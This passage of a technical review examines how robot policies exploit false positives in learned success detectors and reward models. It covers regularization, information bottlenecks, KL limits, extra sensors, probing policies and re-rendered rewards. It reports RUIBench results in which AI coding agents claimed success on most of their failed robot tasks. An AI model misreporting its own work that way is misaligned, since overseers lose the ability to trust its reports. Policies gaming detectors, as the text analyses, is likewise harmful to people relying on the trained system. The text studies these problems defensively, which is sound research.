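where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the images. A *gradient penalty* encourages this by adding to the loss whenever the slope of f at sampled images departs from a target. *Spectral normalization* enforces it by dividing each layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch any input. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) argues that weight decay, dropout and mixup encourage the same smoothness less directly.

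In the broadest comparison, Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalization did best overall across ten simulated tasks, with gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay close behind. Discriminators trained on human demonstrations needed more regularization than those trained on a program's demonstrations, probably because people's movements contain more quirks to memorize. Limiting the discriminator's capacity also helped. A single hidden layer was enough on every task, and smaller layers worked significantly better with human demonstrations.

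For the methods that have settings of their own, these worked best:

| Method | Best setting |
|---|---|
| Mixup | α = 1 on almost all tasks |
| Dropout | 50% of inputs and 75% of hidden units |
| Gradient penalty | Strength 1, with a target slope of 1 on most tasks |
| Weight decay | Strength 10, far above normal practice |

The weight-decay figure applies to a variant that shrinks the weights separately from the loss, so it isn't comparable with the 0.01 above. Orsini and colleagues measured the policies' performance rather than how many failures the discriminators accepted. The results support using these methods to steady training but provide little evidence about false positives.

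Camera images, which these discriminators didn't receive, raise a further difficulty because an irrelevant change can alter the pixels more than one that determines whether the task succeeded. An 84×84 colour image contains 21,168 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1 and a brighter room raises each by 0.1, the image changes by a Euclidean distance of 14.5. A mug that slightly overhangs the coaster might change 20 pixels by 0.5 in each colour, a distance of only 3.9. A limit on steepness therefore allows the score to change nearly four times as much with the lighting as with the overhang.

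A limit that is too strict can even create false positives. If a correctly placed mug scores 0.95, the overhanging mug could score as low as 0.28 with K = 1. With K = 0.25, it could score no lower than 0.88, which would pass a cut-off of 0.85.

### The information bottleneck

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit how much the discriminator can find out about each image. An encoder first turns the image x into a short list of numbers, z, with random noise added. The discriminator sees only z. Training minimizes the usual loss plus

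b · ( average KL( E(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) − I )

where E(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for that image, r(z) is a fixed bell curve that doesn't depend on the image, and I is the information limit. The weight b rises while the encoding exceeds the limit and falls while it is below.

A discriminator needs one bit of information per image to tell two equally common sources apart perfectly, so a lower limit forces it to make some mistakes. Suppose z is a single number with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and r is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an encoder centres success examples on +1 and the policy's states on −1, the KL divergence is 0.5, the limit that Peng and colleagues used for their motion tasks. The ideal discriminator then scores the two centres 0.88 and 0.12. Centring the two groups on +5 and −5 would separate them almost perfectly and drive the policy's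 score almost to 0, but it would raise the divergence to 12.5.

The bottleneck's main effect is therefore to keep the reward informative. Peng and colleagues tested it on a simulated human figure that learned acrobatic movements from one motion-capture recording each. The table gives the average error in the joint angles, in radians, over three runs:

| Discriminator | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
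|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| Noise added to inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Adding noise without an information limit worked less well, because the network can learn an encoding that makes the noise negligible. Adjusting b during training also worked better than any fixed value tested. When b was too small, the bottleneck had no effect, and when it was large, the figure learned quickly at first but ended up worse. Regularizers don't always combine well. In a separate test on image generation, training tended to diverge when the bottleneck was used with spectral normalization.

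When its only demonstration was 64×64-pixel video, the figure learned to run with the bottleneck but not without it. The discriminator with the bottleneck also responded more to coherent areas around the figure. This fits the hope that limiting information forces a network to ignore irrelevant detail, but that isn't guaranteed, because a bottleneck keeps whatever best separates the two sources. If the success photographs were taken in the morning and the robot has mastered the task by the afternoon, the bottleneck will keep the difference in light between the photographs and the robot's own images.

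An experiment by Peng and colleagues comes closer to testing resistance to exploitation. They learned rewards in two mazes, froze them, and trained new policies in mirror images of those mazes. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method on which VICE's discriminator is based. In the harder maze, the standard version and the version with a gradient penalty both failed, with average returns near 0. The bottleneck alone raised the average return to 74, with a large spread between runs, and adding a gradient penalty raised it to 157, about the same as the expert's 153. In the easier maze, a gradient penalty alone did as well as the combination. Smoother rewards evidently worked better when reused, at least where the state was only a two-dimensional position.

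### Why a smooth classifier can still be wrong

Smoothness limits how fast a score changes, but the score can still reach any value far from the training data. Suppose a classifier's score can change by at most K = 1 per unit of distance between images, and it correctly scores a failure image at 0.05. An image of an arm hovering over an empty coaster could still score 0.999 without breaking the limit, even if that failure is its nearest training example, at a distance of 10.

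The other methods have the same limitation. Mixup trains on blends of existing images, and augmentation trains on altered copies of them, so neither adds the hovering arm if the original images don't include it. Weight decay makes the score rise more slowly, but the score can still keep rising beyond the last training example. Xu and Denil illustrate the result with a reward curve that matches every labelled state but greatly overestimates the reward across a wide unlabelled region.

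A smooth false positive can be easier to exploit than an isolated one because the score rises as the robot approaches it, just as it does near the goal. If the engineer keeps retraining the classifier on visited states, smoothness also helps correct the error, because a failure label on one hovering pose lowers the scores of similar poses before the robot tries them. If the classifier is frozen, only better examples or better observations can correct the error.

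### Limiting how far the policy moves

The remaining option is to accept the detector's errors and keep the policy from changing enough to exploit them. An engineer can subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, or stop training early.

Luo and colleagues measured what stopping early would have achieved on their second drawer layout and how far the policies had moved at each checkpoint. The table compares ROBOMETER with the product of ROBOMETER and the small classifier, each averaged over five runs. Distance is the KL divergence per decision, and the other columns give changes in percentage points.

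| Round | ROBOMETER: distance | Success | Wrong-object failures | Product: distance | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 | 0.55 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 | 1.20 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 | 1.80 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

With ROBOMETER, wrong-object failures had increased at every checkpoint. Stopping at round 10 would have prevented most of that increase, but it would also have given up most of the improvement in success. At each checkpoint, the robot had gained only about two successes for every additional wrong-object failure. Luo and colleagues conclude that gentler optimization only slows the growth of these failures. The policies trained on the product moved slightly further without the same increase, so distance itself wasn't the cause.

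An explicit penalty didn't prevent the collapse of the noise selectors either. Both runs in which wrong-object failures rose to more than 50 of 64 attempts used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. The selector started with equal probabilities for 24 options, so its divergence couldn't exceed log 24, about 3.2, and the penalty couldn't exceed 0.13. ROBOMETER's average score rose by more than 0.4 in both runs. The algorithm rescales rewards before applying the penalty, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the penalty was too weak to matter.

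### When a limit helps

A limit works much better against failures that the starting policy rarely produces. To raise an outcome from a starting share p₀ to a share q, any policy must move at least

q · log( q/p₀ ) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/(1 − p₀) )

in KL divergence over whole attempts. This holds whatever the detector's scores are.

| Starting share of the failure | Divergence needed to reach 25% | Divergence needed to reach 90% |
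|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.60 | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| 0.001% | 2.3 | 10.0 |

The top row matches the first drawer layout, where wrong-object failures rose from 14% to 25%. A very small policy change can produce this rise, so a limit strict enough to prevent it would also block nearly all useful learning.

Suppose the starting policy succeeds in 20% of attempts and reaches a false positive in 0.1%. The detector scores success at 0.9, the false positive at 1 and everything else at 0. Under the exponential tilt, a policy limited to a divergence of 1.15 would succeed in 90% of attempts and reach the false positive in 0.7%. With much weaker regularization (1/β = 100), it would reach the false positive in 99%. The limit helps because the starting policy already succeeds often enough that a small change is sufficient.

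By the same reasoning, limiting policy change is little use for a robot that starts with random movements. Its successes may be as rare as the classifier's false positives, and a policy that stays close to random movement can't do the task.

Real policies also move much further than these figures suggest. The drawer policies moved by about 2 per decision, or about 160 over an attempt's 75 decisions, mostly through changes that had little effect on the outcome. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary training therefore can't guarantee that a policy won't exploit even a very rare false positive, though it may delay the exploitation. This is consistent with the language-model experiments of Coste and colleagues, in which a small penalty stopped exploitation only when combined with a pessimistic ensemble.

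An engineer can use the labelled attempts from the four-step test to judge whether limiting policy change is worth trying. If a known type of failure never occurs in 512 attempts, it probably makes up less than 0.6% of the starting policy's attempts, and a limit may keep it rare while success improves. If it occurs in one attempt in seven, as in the drawer task, the engineer needs to correct the reward.

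## Changing what the detector observes

A camera in front of a closed door can't show whether the latch behind it has engaged. If the robot's task is to lock the door, success and failure give the same image, so a detector that receives only that image must score them equally. More labels, retraining, ensembles and regularization can't remove this kind of false positive, so the engineer has to change what the detector observes.

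### When success and failure look the same

Suppose the training data include 1,000 images of the closed door, 300 with the latch engaged and 700 without. The images are identical, so a classifier must accept them all or reject them all. Accepting them all produces 700 errors and rejecting them all produces 300, so the lowest possible error rate is 30%. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the classifier gives these images a score of 0.3, and more labels would only bring the score closer to 0.3.

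For any collection of images, the lowest attainable error rate is

Σₒ min( P(o, success), P(o, failure) )

where P(o, success) is the share of the data that consists of image o with a true success, and P(o, failure) is the share that consists of the same image with a failure. The sum is zero only if no image appears with both outcomes.

The detector harms learning more than one would expect from a 30% error rate. If it accepts the closed-door image with probability a, its false positive rate is a and its false negative rate is 1 − a. The factor J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, which measures how much of the true reward remains after random errors, is therefore 0 for every a. The robot receives the same reward for closing the door as for locking it, and closing it is easier.

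VICE also cannot distinguish success from a failure that looks the same. If every success example shows a closed door, and the robot always closes the door but never latches it, the ideal discriminator settles at 0.5, just as it does when the robot has mastered the task.

In assembly tasks, cameras often can't see the evidence of success. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) describes a USB plug that covers its own port as it goes in, so the wrist camera can't confirm the alignment. Another task uses keys that look identical but differ in length, so only the contact force shows when a key is fully inserted.

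Sometimes the detector only needs a longer recording. With two frames, it can tell a walking figure from one holding a walking pose, and a video may show the latch before the door hides it.

However, some false successes occur even when the evidence of failure is available. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, on robot tasks. They claimed completion in 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed attempts, respectively, although the failure was often visible in the final images. Reporting failed actions to the agent reduced the rate of false claims only from 87.5% to 81.2%. If people can tell success from failure in the detector's images, a new sensor is unnecessary.

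### More cameras

A second camera can separate two states that look the same to the first. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared one-camera and multi-camera versions of the same reward model on 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. A third succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed. The one-camera version judged 83.9% of the attempts correctly and the multi-camera version 92.8%. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to moments when something blocked one view, but don't report how many of the corrected errors were false positives.

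Averaging the scores from separate cameras can obscure what the clearest view shows. If a blocked camera gives a failed attempt a score of 0.95 and a clear one gives it 0.05, the average is 0.5, even though the clear image shows the failure. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, found a similar problem when they used ROBOMETER to estimate progress on a simulated cube-picking task. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.788 when they used the best camera alone, but only 0.434 when they averaged the estimates from the best and worst cameras.

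Tu and colleagues then adapted ROBOMETER to process both images together, along with each camera's position and direction. On four simulated tasks, its average error was 41% to 69% lower than when they averaged the estimates of adapted one-camera models. Most of the improvement over a simpler two-camera model came from how the network combined the images rather than from the camera position data. They point out that this data can help the model interpret what a camera shows but can't recover what an obstacle hides.

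The method requires calibrated cameras. The real recordings contained no failed attempts, and nobody has yet trained a policy on the resulting scores. A policy could also learn to block both views, as earlier policies learned to block one.

### Touch, force and joint readings

Other sensors can measure what a camera can't show. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put touch sensors on both fingers of a gripper and trained a network to estimate progress from how the sensor surfaces deformed. They added this estimate to an existing task reward. The success rate rose from 34% to 56% on threading a simulated nut, and from 37% to 97% on picking up a cube with a real arm. Touch helped these policies learn, but they were also trained on the existing reward, so the experiments don't test whether a touch-based detector resists exploitation.

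Wu and colleagues divide each sequence of readings by its largest deformation, which helps the network generalize to new objects but discards how hard the fingers pressed. A detector that checks whether a screw is tight might need that information.

Joint readings are the easiest option to add because most arms already record them. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, June 2026) measured in simulation how well they expose false successes. A two-armed robot passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi randomly shifted the objects and changed their friction so that some attempts failed, then kept 500 attempts per task that the robot's own check had marked as successful. According to the simulator, 47.6% of these cube attempts and 31.8% of these peg attempts had failed.

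Bedi then trained two detectors to find these failures. One used 39 statistics of the joints' velocities, and the other used only the object's position and visible area in the final camera image. On 150 test attempts per task, they performed as follows:

| Task | Detector | False successes caught | True successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the cube | Joint velocities | 97% | 98% |
| Passing the cube | Camera image | 99% | 99% |
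| Inserting the peg | Joint velocities | 65% | 81% |
| Inserting the peg | Camera image | 94% | 99% |

Bedi warns that the joint-velocity results are upper bounds, because the simulator added no sensor noise. In the first 100 steps of the cube task, the velocity measure averaged 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. That difference of 0.001 is about one standard deviation only because the simulated movements hardly vary. If a real sensor added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference would be only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is nearly useless for judging a single attempt.

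Some of the signal may also come from where the object started instead of how the attempt ended. In the peg task, the scripted controller steers towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path reflects how far Bedi had shifted the peg. Adding force readings made no measurable difference. The study used only one random seed. Its camera detector identified the object by colour, so its high scores may not carry over to scenes where the gripper hides the object.

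Joint readings can work on a real robot if success produces a strong enough physical event. Kumar, S and colleagues (2025), in *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies*, recorded about 500 insertions with a Franka arm, including bottle lids, USB-C cables and spectacle lenses. A part that snaps into place jolts the arm. When they trained the same kind of network on each sensor separately, joint velocity gave the highest F1 score:

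| Sensor | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 0.88 |
| Force along the direction of insertion | 0.87 |
| Joint effort | 0.86 |
| Accelerometer | 0.81 |
| Contact microphone | 0.72 |
| Pressure pads in the fingers | 0.69 |
| Sideways force | 0.62 |

These networks became unreliable on live data, where nobody had marked in advance when the snap would occur. A network designed for live use, which took only joint velocity as input, scored 0.978 on recorded test data. Kumar and colleagues caution that the signal may be too weak on robots with high friction or high gear ratios.

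The arm followed preset straight-line movements, so no policy could exploit the detector. A policy rewarded for the jolt alone might learn to knock the part against its housing. Also requiring a high camera score would make this harder.

An extra sensor costs money, takes time to install and often needs calibration. If only the detector uses it, the robot needs it only during training.

### Testing the result by action

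A person checks a lock by pulling on the door. *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots* (Huang, Hu and Jayaraman, 2022) describes how to train a robot to make such checks. Its *interactive reward function* is a second policy, the probe, which acts on the finished result until an ordinary observation shows whether the task succeeded.

The method needs physical examples of success, such as doors that are actually locked, because the robot can't pull on a photograph. It has four steps:

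1. Use VICE to train a first task policy and a classifier, D, that scores single observations.
2. Run this policy and treat its results as failures.
3. Train the probe on both success examples and the first policy's results. At each step, it earns log D(o) if it started from a success example and log(1 − D(o)) if it started from one of the policy's results. It therefore learns actions that leave real successes looking successful and make failures look like failures.
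4. Train the final task policy. It earns D(o) at each step, plus a bonus at the end of λ · D(o\*), where o\* is the observation after the probe has finished.

Suppose a closed door scores 0.9 whether or not it is latched. After a pull, a latched door still scores 0.9, but an unlatched one swings open and scores 0.1. With the paper's λ of 1,000, the reward for the last step is about 901 for the latched door and 101 for the unlatched one. A smaller λ makes the bonus too small compared with the rewards for the earlier steps. The robot locked the door in 64% of attempts with λ = 1,000, but only 32% with λ = 10.

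Huang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which the robot's normal observations don't show whether it has succeeded. In simulation, a robotic hand had to lock a door, and an arm had to stack three identical-looking blocks with the heaviest at the bottom. A real robotic hand had to turn a valve, standing in for a screw, until it was tight. The probes learned to pull the door, poke the bottom block and gently twist the valve in the loosening direction. They correctly identified success or failure in 99% of cases for the door, 85% for the blocks and 98% for the valve.

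| Reward | Door locked | Blocks stacked correctly | Screw tightened (real robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE | 3% | 31% | 2% |
| Hand-written probe | Not tested | 61% | 85% |
| Learned probe | 64% | 85% | 82% |
| True state | 71% | 96% | 87% |
| Learned probe, also used to check and retry | 96% | 88% | 99% |

The simulated results are averages over five training runs. The task policy succeeded much more often when it had the same observations but a reward based on probing, which is strong evidence that VICE had failed because of the missing information. The observations were measured positions and angles chosen to imitate perfect vision, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with camera images.

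In the last row, the robot also uses the probe after training. If the check fails, the robot resumes the task, for up to ten rounds. This helped most with the door, because the policy couldn't observe when it had turned the latch far enough. The policy trained on the true state had the same difficulty and often turned the latch too far. When the researchers let that policy retry up to ten times and used the simulator to signal when to stop, it reached 98%.

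Probing adds robot time to every training attempt. Training the screw policy took about ten hours on the real hand. Supplying success examples can be an even larger burden. The researchers needed only one tightened screw, which the probe could test repeatedly, but they needed 110 locked doors. They needed about 7,000 block towers because poking often knocked them over.

The method also labels every result from the first policy as a failure, so it suits tasks where that policy nearly always fails. Probing offers no advantage when the result is plainly visible. On a task that only required closing the door, VICE succeeded in 100% of attempts and the probing method in 99%.

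A probe can also give false positives. A door that is jammed but not latched would pass a pull test, and a policy might learn to jam it. The true success rates suggest this was not a serious problem in these tasks, but a different task might need more than one kind of probe.

Similar checks have since appeared for software agents that operate computers. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes an agent that updated a spreadsheet correctly, but the screen had not refreshed. A model that judged only the screenshot rejected the work, while one that could inspect the underlying file accepted it. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to decide when such a check is necessary, and bases its reward on both the verdict and whether it made a check. A robot that probed only when the first detector was uncertain would save time, but it would miss that detector's confident false positives.

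### Removing misleading evidence

In the drawer task, the camera showed which drawer the robot had opened, but ROBOMETER still gave high scores for opening the wrong one. Luo and colleagues corrected this without labels or retraining by removing the movement that had earned the undeserved score. Their *re-rendered reward* works as follows:

1. After an attempt, load the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames that ROBOMETER will receive.
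2. Return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its position at the start of the attempt. Leave the robot and the named objects where they were.
3. Render the eight frames again from the same camera.
4. Give them to ROBOMETER with the original instruction, and use its success probability for the last frame as the reward.

If the robot has pulled open the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm making the same movement while that drawer stays where it started. The corrected version of ROBOMETER that passed the four-step test before training scores these frames. The reset greatly lowered the scores of wrong-object failures on both tasks but barely changed the scores of successes, which fell from 0.64 to 0.61 on the drawer task.

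The researchers then trained policies on the new reward and on two alternatives. The first was a control that rendered the frames again but left every object where the robot had put it, to test whether re-rendering alone made a difference. The second kept ROBOMETER's original score but cancelled it whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm.

| Task and reward | Runs | Successes per run | Wrong-object failures per run |
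|---|---|---|---|
| **Stacking, 128 test attempts** | | | |
| Before training | – | 24 | 26 |
| Re-rendered with objects reset | 3 | 102–106 | 0 |
| Re-rendered without the reset | 3 | 1–29 | 47–91 |
| **Drawer, 512 test attempts** | | | |
| Before training | – | 88 | 72 |
| Re-rendered with objects reset | 3 | 159–162 | 72–92 |
| Re-rendered without the reset | 1 | 145 | 133 |
| Score cancelled if an unnamed object moved | 1 | 25 | 29 |

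The control shows that resetting the objects made the difference. On the drawer task, the re-rendered reward worked about as well as rewarding true completion. The two differed by 0.4 percentage points in success rate and by less than 0.1 points in wrong-object failures, with margins of about 2 to 3 points.

Cancelling the score whenever another drawer moved by more than 1 mm failed because the robot rarely opened the middle drawer without nudging another one. The rule would have cancelled 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, and training with it reduced successes to 25. A looser limit might have cancelled fewer, but Luo and colleagues report results only for 1 mm. Re-rendering needs no such limit because it removes the credit for moving other objects without penalizing the movement.

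The improvement carried over to the real Franka arm. Policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward had a wrong-object rate 13.3 percentage points lower than those trained on ordinary ROBOMETER scores (95% interval about 3 to 23). Both groups succeeded about equally often. The researchers tested the policies trained on the re-rendered reward after the others instead of mixing the trials, so a gradual change in the robot or its surroundings could account for some of the difference.

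Re-rendering corrects only errors that come from moving unnamed objects. If ROBOMETER accepts a middle drawer that is only partly open, the re-rendered frames will show the same partly open drawer. The reward also ignores side effects, so a robot that opened the correct drawer but knocked over a vase would get the same reward as one that left the vase standing, unless the instruction mentioned the vase. The method could also mislead the detector in tasks where the robot has to move an object the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box in front of the drawer.

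The main requirement is a simulator that stores the position of every object and can render the scene again. Someone also has to specify which simulated objects the instruction names. A robot that learns entirely in the real world has no saved state to restore, so an engineer would have to edit the camera images instead, which Luo and colleagues did not try.
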